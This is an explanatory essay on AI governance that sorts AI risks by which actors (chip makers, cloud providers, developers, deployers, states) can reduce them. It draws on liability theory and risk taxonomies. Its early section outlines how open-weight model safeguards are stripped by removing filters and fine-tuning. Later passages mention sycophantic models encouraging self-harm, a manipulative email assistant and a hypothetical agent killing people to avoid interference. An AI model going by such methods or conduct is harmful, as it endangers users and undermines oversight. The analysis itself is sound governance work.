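# Sorting AI Risks by the Actors Who Can Govern Them

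## AI risks and the actors around them

An AI risk is a possible harm from building or using artificial intelligence. Some of these harms are familiar, such as biased hiring decisions or fraud with cloned voices. Others would be far larger, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Many organisations can influence whether an AI system causes harm, including chip makers, the laboratories that train models, the businesses that build products on them, and the governments that write the rules. Each can help reduce some risks but has almost no influence over others.

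### Hosted and open-weight models

Web browser makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches their users. Until users receive the fix, an attacker can read the code, work out which flaw it repairs, and write a program that breaks into their browsers. The attacker could ask an AI model to do this work.

If the model's developer hosts it, the model runs on machines the developer controls, and the attacker reaches it through a website or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). Filters on those machines can screen both the request and the model's answer, and staff can investigate and close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, adds that a hosting developer can limit how fast an account sends requests, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model.

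Suppose the attacker now makes the same request of an open-weight model on a private computer. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. What the attacker types can stay on the computer. If the developer released a filter with the model, the attacker can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. The model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on harmful examples can undo that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because a suitable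 prompt gets the model to write them itself.

The harm is the same in both cases, but different people could stop it. In the second case, the developer's chance to act came earlier, when it chose what to train the model on and whether to publish the weights. Hugging Face, a website where people download models, can remove versions altered for attacks, but not copies people have already downloaded. The browser maker can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which protects users whichever model the attacker has.

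This example is close to a real one. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used unreleased Firefox fixes to create working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

This contrast is slightly too simple, though. A home computer cannot run every open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues note that the largest take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which leaves their misuse mostly to well-resourced attackers. An attacker who rents the hardware also depends on a cloud company, which could in principle refuse to provide it. But one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else, and small models catch up quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that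 a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was 6 to 7 months in October.

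Attackers still get past the safeguards on hosted models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. But hosting gives the developer the opportunity to notice and respond when this happens.

A developer can keep a model private, offer it through an app or an API, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines, publish the weights, or publish the training data and code as well. Some models become more open over time. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened broader access, and finally published the full weights. Each step changed who could stop a given misuse.

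Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After an update in April 2025 made its hosted model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Publishing weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model directly and organisations with sensitive data can run it without sending that data to anyone.

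### The supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisations behind AI as a network, because they supply, fund and buy from one another in loops. For a first look, it is easier to follow the network in a line from the chips to the public.

The first actors are the chip makers. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. These companies control what hardware exists and who they sell it to. They see the orders, but ordinarily have little idea what a chip is computing once it is in someone else's data centre.

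Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own data centres full of these chips and rent them out. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, and it can cut them off. It does not normally read what they do with the machines. (Chip makers and cloud providers together are the compute providers, "compute" being the trade's word for computing power.)

The developer picks the training data, trains the model, decides what to test for, adds the safeguards and chooses how to release it. No other actor shapes the model as much, and the developer usually knows most about how it fails. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer does not know how people will use it.

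A deployer is an organisation that puts the model into a product, a service or its own work. For example, a software firm might build a tutoring app with it, or a bank might use it to sort loan applications. Reed and colleagues would call the bank a professional user, while the EU's AI Act calls it a deployer. Deployers decide what the model may access, such as customer records or payments, and whether a person checks its output. They are often smaller and less technically able than developers, but they are the ones who adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

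The user types the request, or sets the goal and lets the system pursue it. Users know best what they are trying to do, but may know nothing about the faults that people further up the chain have already found. The last group is the affected public, which is everyone who feels the effects without having helped produce them. It includes the loan applicant and the person whose browser the attacker breaks into. These people have almost no control over the system, though they may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong.

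Reed and colleagues give some reasons why information doesn't pass easily along this chain. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks appear only when somebody combines several components and puts the result to use. As a result, nobody sees the whole chain, which is a problem for any law that holds one party responsible for everything.

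Other actors are outside the chain and mostly influence what those inside it do. States pass and enforce laws, control exports and fund research. Standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, define good practice. Auditors check whether a company follows such standards or its own policies, but they can only check what the company lets them see. Insurers charge for covering losses and can attach conditions to the cover. None of these actors can change a chatbot's answers directly, but a new law or the loss of insurance may lead the company that can to do so.

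One company often holds several of these positions. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of a chatbot, which makes it both a developer and a deployer. Microsoft rents out data centres, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and sells products built on OpenAI's models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has also used those models, through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. States hold more than one position too, since a government that regulates AI companies often buys from them as well. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by who supplies whom, the US military and federal agencies were near the bottom, among the customers.

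The same data give a rough idea of how many actors are in each part of the chain. Cen and colleagues had a language model extract relationships from over 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. The best-connected tenth of firms accounted for about 80% of established ties between companies. Ties concerning chips and computing involved 740 companies, but were as concentrated as if about 18 equally connected companies held them all. These figures count reported deals, not money, and the search started from 36 large model developers, so it covers the companies around them best. Still, the general pattern seems right, with few actors at the top of the chain and a great many at the bottom.

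### How people usually classify AI risks

A risk's severity, in the sense that matters for deciding what to worry about, is its expected harm, which is the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as severe as the certainty of a thousand deaths, since both come to a thousand expected deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "severity" to mean size alone and treats probability separately.

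The best starting point for identifying AI risks is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched the literature and asked experts for suggestions, then extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 existing lists and frameworks they found. To classify them all, they tried to fit the risks into published classifications and altered the categories until the fit was good, which produced two taxonomies.

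The first sorts risks by the kind of harm or hazard. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" or "overreliance and unsafe use". The older frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24.

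The second taxonomy sorts risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the harm came before or after deployment, with an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases. In the frameworks, AI systems caused 42% of the risks and humans caused 38%. Intended and unintended outcomes each accounted for 35% of the risks. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it.

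Both taxonomies are useful for checking that nothing is missing, but they do not show a policymaker whom to approach. For example, a minister who wants fewer break-ins of the kind described above would find them in the first taxonomy under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", whether the attacker used a hosted model or an open-weight one. The minister still would not know whether to contact the developer, Hugging Face, a cloud company or the browser maker. Only a few subdomains suggest whom to approach, such as "environmental harm", which points towards data centre operators, and "governance failure", which points towards governments.

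The taxonomy of causes does record who caused the harm, but its only named options are "human" and "AI". "Human" covers the attacker, the engineer who skipped a test and the executive who brought the launch forward. "AI" is even less useful to the minister, because nobody can summon or fine a model and the label does not name the organisation behind it. Timing helps a little more, since few people besides the developer have access to a model before deployment. But the remedy may belong to a different stage from the cause. The browser attack happens after deployment, yet Tse and colleagues count filtering dangerous material out of the training data, long before release, among the most durable defences for open-weight models.

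Slattery and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to design interventions, with training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for risks that AI systems cause. This seems too simple. Training will not reform an attacker, and a technical standard has to apply to someone who can comply with it. A developer can follow a rule on monitoring users for a model it hosts, but not for an open-weight model once the weights are released. The repository was not meant to settle such questions, though. It also leaves out likelihood and severity, and Slattery and colleagues say it remains unclear how companies and governments should best reduce the risks.

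In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts about the 24 risks. They drew on research into risk governance to identify who has the capability, the obligation and the causal influence to reduce a risk. An actor can have one of these without the others. A developer, for example, may well have a duty to prevent the misuse of a model it has published but no longer have any means of doing so.

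### Three questions

That leaves three questions.

1. Can anyone sort AI risks by the actor with the power to reduce them? That power is the actor's leverage, roughly the amount of expected harm it could remove. A sorting of this kind would give the minister a name to ring, provided that most risks have one main actor, or at least a short list.
2. Where do severity and governability part? The governability of a risk is the most that any realistic combination of actors could reduce it at an acceptable cost. The gravest risks might also be the ones that everybody is badly placed to reduce, or they might not.
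3. What should governments, companies and researchers do first? Severity alone is a poor guide, since effort spent on a grave risk achieves little if nobody has a way to reduce it. Governability alone is no better, because it would send everyone off to fix whatever is easiest.

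## What it means for an actor to have leverage over a risk

An actor's leverage over a risk is how much it could reduce the expected harm through the actions available to it, after others have adjusted to those actions.

"Could" means that leverage depends on what an actor is able to do, whether or not it does it. What an actor can do also changes over time. OpenAI had far more leverage over the misuse of gpt-oss-120b the day before it published the weights than the day after. Others adjust because they have their own aims. If a developer turns away an attacker who then gets the same help from a rival's model, the developer has not reduced the harm.

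The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), an international standard on companies' responsibilities to the people they affect, define leverage more narrowly. Under the Principles, a company has leverage if it can change the wrongful practices of another party that causes harm. The definition used here also covers a company's ability to address harm that the company itself causes, which the Principles say it should stop.

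### Cause, duty, liability and suffering

Leverage is easy to confuse with other relations between an actor and a harm, and some researchers merge them on purpose, as Saeri and colleagues did when they defined responsibility.

An actor can have leverage over a harm it did not cause. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice, calls her father and demands a ransom. The father's bank had no part in the fraud, but it can hold the transfer for a few hours while somebody calls the daughter.

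Duty can move without leverage moving with it. The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, roughly the firm that puts it on the market. Under Article 25, another firm can become the provider instead, for instance by changing the system substantially. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, sets out what the first firm still owes. It has to cooperate, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But the main duties now belong to the new provider, even if the first firm is the only one able to retrain the model underneath. (The transfer applies to that one system, and the separate duties of general-purpose model developers stay where they were.)

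Liability means having to pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using other software, prepares a payment to the wrong supplier because its memory component has mixed up two accounts, and an employee approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. The employee might have caught this error but can't repair the component, which may make the same mistake again.

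Lawmakers sometimes divide liability by fault rather than leverage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault when automated decisions lead to discrimination claims. Fault and leverage overlap, since a court will often consider what each side could reasonably have done. But a company that behaved badly may owe most of the damages even if the other company could have prevented more of the harm.

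The people who suffer a harm often have the least leverage over it. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant can complain but cannot change the model. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One exception is the father in the fraud example, who has a good deal of leverage because he can hang up and ring his daughter.

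### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented, but it makes the definition easier to use:

leverage = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − substitution)

Coverage is the share of the expected harm that comes through routes involving the actor. Effectiveness is the share of that harm the actor can stop. Substitution is the share of the stopped harm that returns by another route. The fraction of the total expected harm that the actor could remove is coverage × effectiveness × (1 − substitution).

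Suppose attackers use AI to break into people's browsers, and 40% of the expected harm involves one developer's popular hosted model. The developer's filters and account checks could stop 80% of that harm, but attackers would cause half of the stopped harm anyway by switching to a rival's model. The developer's leverage over the risk is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. If the break-ins would otherwise cost $100 million a year, the developer could prevent $16 million of those losses.

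Now another company publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. Nine-tenths of the harm that the developer stops now happens anyway, so substitution rises to 0.9, and leverage falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.032, or $3.2 million. The developer has lost four-fifths of its leverage because of the other company's release, even though its own filters work as well as before. The true fall would probably be larger, since some attackers would switch to the open-weight model before being blocked, which would reduce coverage too.

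Substitution is high in this example because attackers look for another way in. But if a developer corrects an accidental bias in a model that sorts loan applications, nobody looks for another biased model to restore the harm, so substitution may be close to zero. With the same coverage and effectiveness, a developer should therefore have more leverage over accidents than over deliberate misuse. Substitution can even exceed 1 if blocked attackers move to a model that helps them more, in which case blocking them does more harm than good.

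Coverage can sum to more than 1 across actors, because a single route often passes through several of them. In a small country with one phone company and one large bank, for example, half of cloned-voice frauds might use one company's voice model, 80% might go through the phone company, and 90% might end in a transfer from the bank. Coverage would then add up to 2.2. Each of these companies might be able to stop many of the same frauds, so the risk has several possible governors.

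For other risks, no actor has leverage. Nearly every route to a harm might pass through one chip maker, but the chip maker's effectiveness is about zero if it cannot tell a fraudster's computation from a film studio's. Or the routes might run through thousands of private computers, so that no single actor covers more than a small fraction of them.

The leverage of different actors doesn't simply add up either. If the voice company and the bank could each independently stop half of a set of frauds, together they would stop three-quarters, because the bank would stop half of the frauds that the voice company missed. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law article about the professionals who vet business deals, extends the theory to cases like this, where one professional's power to deter fraud depends on the others. It also finds that splitting the work among specialists leaves gaps between them. With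 AI, actors may instead achieve more together than their separate efforts would add up to. Two rival developers may have almost no leverage if only one acts, because attackers can switch to the other, but quite a lot if both act.

Substitution is probably the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because a developer can count the requests it refuses but usually doesn't know what the people who made them did next.

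### What leverage requires

To be effective, an actor needs technical means, authority and information. Lacking any one of them can bring its effectiveness close to zero.

Technical means are the filters, off switches, software updates and so on that change what an AI system does or who can use it.

Authority is the legal or contractual right to use those means. A cloud company can physically switch off any customer's machines, but its contracts may allow this only on certain grounds. Regulators in other industries have dealt with this by requiring companies to acquire the authority they lack. *The New Gatekeepers*, a legal study of private firms that act as public enforcers, explains that these firms' contracts must include a right to inspect third parties, and that the firms must pressure or punish any violators they find.

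Actors in AI often lack the information they need to have leverage over a risk. Cen and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon", from earlier research, for the limit of what a company can see in the supply chain. This limit tends to lie just beyond the firms the company has contracts with. For example, a developer may know the software firm that pays for its model but not the schools that use the firm's tutoring app. Cen and colleagues also cite Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume a central control that doesn't match engineers' actual roles. An engineer who works on one component may be unable to prevent misuse of the finished product.

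An actor that lacks leverage can sometimes gain it. The UN suggests that a company could gain leverage over a business partner by offering incentives, helping the partner improve its abilities, or working with others. If none of this works, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

An actor's willingness to act determines whether it uses its leverage, not how much leverage it has. If willingness counted as part of leverage, a company that refused to act would look powerless when it was only reluctant. A lack of leverage and a lack of willingness also need different remedies. A regulator that cannot see inside a data centre needs access and staff, whereas a developer that doesn't want to lose sales needs a reason to act.

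Reluctance can be unconscious. In *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, Laby (2006) compared auditors, who are supposed to be independent of their clients, with lawyers, who are supposed to advance their clients' ends. Drawing on research in psychology, Laby argued that unconscious bias makes advisers who depend on a client check less rigorously. They may sincerely believe that the client's conduct is fine. An AI company's safety staff could easily be in the same position, as could an outside tester who hopes to be rehired.

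Awkwardly, this definition means that a developer has leverage if it could remove its whole contribution to a risk by closing down, however absurd the cost. Cost is considered only when assessing governability.

### Direct and indirect leverage

An actor has direct leverage over a risk if it can change the AI system or its use, and indirect leverage if it can change what another actor does. For example, a developer uses direct leverage when it removes material on dangerous viruses from its training data. A state that requires the developer to do this is using indirect leverage.

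*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of research on governing highly capable AI, draws a similar distinction. It defines key actors as those whose key decisions will significantly shape the outcomes from advanced AI, either directly ("first-order") or by strongly affecting other actors' decisions ("second-order"). A key decision is a hard-to-reverse choice to use one's levers in a way that directly affects whether those outcomes are beneficial. A lever is a tool or intervention that key actors can use to shape the outcome of AI development, the conditions that make it easier or harder to govern, or other key actors' choices. Developers' levers include testing their models for safety, controlling access through the cloud, and issuing licences that forbid certain uses.

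An actor can have a lever but little leverage. A licence is a lever, but it may prevent very little harm because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can ignore it. Maas's definitions also concern who shapes advanced AI as a whole, so a browser maker would probably not count as a key actor, even though it has considerable leverage over browser break-ins.

An actor with indirect leverage over a single company cannot reduce a risk by more than that company could. If a law forces the developer in the model above to use its filters, the harm falls by 16% at most, and by less if the developer complies half-heartedly. But a state can bind many companies at once. Suppose a law covers every hosted model, and hosted models account for 80% of the harm. Attackers whom one developer blocks would have fewer alternatives, so substitution might fall to 0.2. The harm would then fall by 0.8 × 0.8 ×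 0.8 = 0.51, or 51%, over three times what the developer could achieve alone, with filters that are no better. This works only until a good enough open-weight model appears, because attackers can then switch to it, just as they could switch away from the single developer.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Legal scholars were arguing about who should have to prevent harm long before AI became a concern. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gave one influential answer. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's book the most important in fifty years of tort theory, the theory of who should pay for injuries and other wrongs.

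Calabresi proposes placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a machine causes accidents that cost $100 a year. The manufacturer could prevent them with a $20 guard, or the workers could prevent them with $50 of extra care. If the manufacturer has to pay for the accidents, it will fit the guard, because $20 is less than $100. If the workers have to pay, they will spend $50 to get the same result. So the manufacturer should be liable, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require deciding who behaved badly.

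Applied to AI, this argument mostly points towards developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the cheapest cost avoiders. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, partly because liability does little to make consumers more careful. Logue therefore looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, which seems a useful correction. An anonymous attacker could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking, but the prospect of a lawsuit won't deter them.

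*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) argues that the concept of the cheapest cost avoider fails for AI because the person closest to the injury, such as a physician, driver or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the system. Segal would instead concentrate liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor". Courts would identify this actor by its control over training data, model design and monitoring, and by its ability to observe risk across a whole population. For example, a company monitoring a model might see that it misses the same kind of tumour in thousands of patients, when a physician sees only one missed tumour.

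Segal seems right about how courts go wrong, but this is less of a problem for Calabresi than the title suggests. A physician who has no cheap way to prevent the error only looks like the cheapest cost avoider.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule picks out only one party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. In the fraud example, making the bank pay for everything would give the voice company and the phone company no reason to help prevent the fraud.

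### Gatekeeper liability

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts may be able to stop a fraud, even with no other power over the client. A cloud company might similarly disrupt a criminal group's misconduct by refusing to rent it machines.

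In most settings, this kind of liability supplements the penalties for the wrongdoers themselves. It is attractive for AI because the wrongdoers may be anonymous or abroad. But its effect depends heavily on whether they can go to someone else. An accountant's refusal achieves very little if the client can easily find a laxer accountant.

The main objection is that gatekeepers may try to escape liability instead of preventing harm. A cloud company that is liable only for misuse it knows about can reduce its liability by not looking for misuse. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls this a "head-in-the-sand" approach and discusses a proposal to discourage it. Under this proposal, gatekeepers would have to act at a lower threshold, before their ties to the client grew too strong, and their information would go to a single regulator.

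*Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies a similar problem in agency law, the body of rules on when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Applied naively to AI, these rules would let operators avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A better test is what the actor could have known and controlled if it had tried. For the developer of an open-weight model, the test should cover the options it had before release.

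### From "can" to "should"

Calabresi and Kraakman both infer what an actor should do from what it can do. It is fairly safe to infer that an actor should not be required to prevent a harm it cannot affect, although it may still owe compensation or an effort to gain some leverage. The inference that an actor should prevent a harm it can affect needs more support.

*Reluctant Guardians* (2007) argues that accountants, lawyers and bankers, who are in business to sell services and not to detect crime, should act as gatekeepers where this is cost-effective. It supports this with a thought experiment in which investors, who both pay for the gatekeeping and benefit from it, choose the best way to protect their own interests. If they choose checks by accountants, then accountants have a duty to carry out those checks.

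This works less well for AI, because the burdens and benefits fall on different people. With stricter filters, a developer's customers face higher prices and refusals of harmless requests, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whose browsers would otherwise be hacked. If the customers alone did the bargaining, they would probably settle for less protection than the strangers would want.

Leverage has a smaller role in the UN's Principles. A company's responsibility depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through its operations, products or services. Leverage helps determine what the company should do about the harm. *UNGPs Appropriate action and the use of leverage*, a note on the Principles, explains that a company's leverage over whoever causes the harm affects its options but not the scope of its responsibility.

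The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the same approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The voluntary guidance is meant for companies that supply inputs such as chips, data and finance, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies in any sector that use them. This approach avoids giving companies duties just because they are able to prevent a harm. The drawback is that a company with no link to a harm has no responsibility for it, even if it could prevent a disaster with almost no effort or expense.

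An actor may also have power that it has no right to use. A cloud provider might catch more misuse if it read all its customers' files, and a state might find more altered models if it searched every home computer. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed enforcement by private firms creates broad "unaccountable authority". AI developers arguably have some of this authority already. A developer decides which questions about viruses its model will answer, and a scientist who is refused despite having a good reason for asking may have nobody to appeal to. Legislators can sometimes make such power legitimate by setting limits and providing for appeals. Where they can't, it may be better for the actor not to use the power.

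Finally, the actor with the power may profit from the risk. A developer racing its rivals gains from launching early, while the public bears much of the danger. The developer still has a duty, arguably a stronger one, but it is unwise to rely on its own judgement of whether it has done enough. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira, 2024) addresses a related problem with the outside advisers who are supposed to help keep companies within the law. It proposes that courts let shareholders inspect documents about these advisers' work to investigate possible misconduct. But an AI company's shareholders may also profit from an early launch, so somebody with no stake in the company would need to see the documents too.

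## Existing attempts to sort AI risks by actor

Researchers have sorted AI risks by who creates them, how people could stop them, and who should deal with them. None of these schemes sorts risks by who has leverage over them, though some come close.

A sorting is exhaustive if every risk has a place in it, and exclusive if no risk has more than one. Ideally, it would also show the minister who wants fewer browser break-ins whom to approach, but a sorting can be exhaustive and exclusive without doing so. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) points out that anyone could sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every risk would fall into one of two groups, but the grouping would be uninformative.

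### Sorting by who made the technology

Critch and Russell's taxonomy covers "societal-scale" harms, which affect a whole society or a very large number of individuals. They modelled it on fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. The user starts with a harm and answers up to five questions about the technology behind it, stopping at the first "no".

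1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility". In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though humans were able to reverse the damage.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, its impact was "bigger than expected". For example, an advice chatbot might become so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs at its suggestion.
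3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it turned out "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn that people use more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and gradually make much of the population distrustful.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference". A company's staff might complain that nobody checks whether its product benefits users, while the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy.
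5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, this is "criminal weaponization", such as fitting delivery drones with explosives. If so, it is "state weaponization", such as using drones for mass killing in a war.

The tree covers every societal-scale harm because each question has only two answers. Much of this coverage comes from the first question, which puts every harm without a single accountable creator into one type. Critch and Russell call this type a hedge against gaps in the others. They argue that an earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy (2015) was not exhaustive because it assumed that a system's creators shared one intention.

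The tree's categories may not be exclusive in practice. People within one company may expect different things from the same product, and it can be hard to say who the creator is. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, knowing that some people will misuse it, and an attacker fine-tunes the model to break into browsers. If the developer is the creator, the case counts as willful indifference, because the developer expected a risk but intended no harm, though this seems harsh on a developer that took every precaution it could think of. If the attacker is the creator, because they made the altered version, the case counts as criminal weaponization.

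Neither answer would lead the minister to the browser maker or to the website that hosts the altered model. The tree sorts harms by who made the technology and what they intended, but the people who could stop a harm are often not the ones who made the technology. For example, to deal with criminals, Critch and Russell suggest that the original developer scramble a program's code so that nobody can remove its safety checks. This would help stop attackers from leaving the filters out of open-weight models, but in 2023 the known methods were too inefficient to be practical. For indifferent companies, they propose outside audits, industry standards and laws. For harms with no single creator, they want institutions that can watch how algorithms interact worldwide, because no individual company may be able to notice the problem.

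So the minister would still need to work out who can act on each type of harm. Critch and Russell chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which kinds of policy might work, and the tree does help with this. A developer whose product turned out worse than expected probably needs better tests, while an indifferent developer may already have the test results and needs a reason to act on them. The tree is therefore quite useful for working out what to say to a developer, once the minister has decided that the developer is the right person to talk to.

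### Sorting by how people could stop the harm

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks of every kind, from asteroids to AI, by how people might intervene. It divides the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover.

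At each stage they ask how a risk could get past the defence, so every risk gets three labels. One of their examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They call this an "unseen" risk at the prevention stage, because a small group sets it off without knowing the danger. At the response stage it is a "leverage" risk, meaning that the damage grows enormously in a few steps (the term doesn't refer to an actor's leverage). At the resilience stage it is an "agency" risk, because something is deliberately trying to reach everyone. An engineered virus released by terrorists is instead labelled "malicious", "cascading" (it spreads in many moderate steps) and "vector" (people carry it with them).

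This works only for fairly specific scenarios. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm is an accident, which better warning systems might prevent, while one that grows out of a conventional war is a conflict, which calls for diplomacy. "AI takeover" is likewise probably too broad to classify until somebody says how it starts.

The three stages also suggest a way to compare actors who do very different things. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

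p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1. Then p is 0.01, or 1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, to 0.5%, even though halving c takes off 0.1 and halving e takes off only 0.05. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that what matters is how many times one can halve each probability, and that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers.

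The same reasoning applies to actors. A developer that halves the chance of an AI catastrophe and a government that halves the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone would reduce the probability of extinction equally. But the developer would reduce expected harm more, because it would also prevent catastrophes that kill millions of people without killing everyone. This is a reason to favour actors who can intervene early, if the resources required are similar.

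The scheme comes closest to sorting by actor at the prevention stage, where Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how many people it takes to trigger the risk, and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. If a small group is enough, such as a company or a military unit, the risk is unseen, accidental or malicious. If it takes a large population, the risk may be "latent", where nobody knows about the damage, as with asbestos for many years. It may also be a "commons" risk, where people know about the damage but carry on, or a "conflict" risk, where they cause it deliberately. The line between small and large groups is vague, somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people, but the division is useful because a government can inspect one company but not a whole population, and may have to negotiate an agreement or change a custom instead.

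Like Critch and Russell, they sort by who creates the risk. They explain that prevention is often most effective at the source, but recognise that one could instead sort by who is in a position to act. "In many cases those creating it have most leverage," they write, although almost any actor could in principle help. This seems right for accidents, where the people running the system can usually change it, but wrong for misuse of AI, at least for practical purposes, because the minister cannot simply ask the attacker to stop.

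Once a policy has been found, somebody still has to adopt it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their classification by origin does not address this step, which may fail because each actor waits for others to take on the burden. Blame can help, because people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. But it also gives them a motive to hide a danger they have created, which can make the danger worse.

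### Asking experts who is responsible

The most direct attempt to connect AI risks with actors is the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, a team mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland. It is a Delphi study, in which experts anonymously answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior.

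The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They considered the 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and seven types of actor:

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI, for a particular industry or task
- deployers
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power, cloud services or data
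- governance actors, who create or enforce laws, regulations, standards or guidelines
- users
- affected stakeholders, who feel the effects of AI indirectly

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts rated each actor's responsibility for addressing a risk from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They rated each actor's vulnerability on a similar scale, which combined how much the actor has to do with AI and how badly the harm would hurt it.

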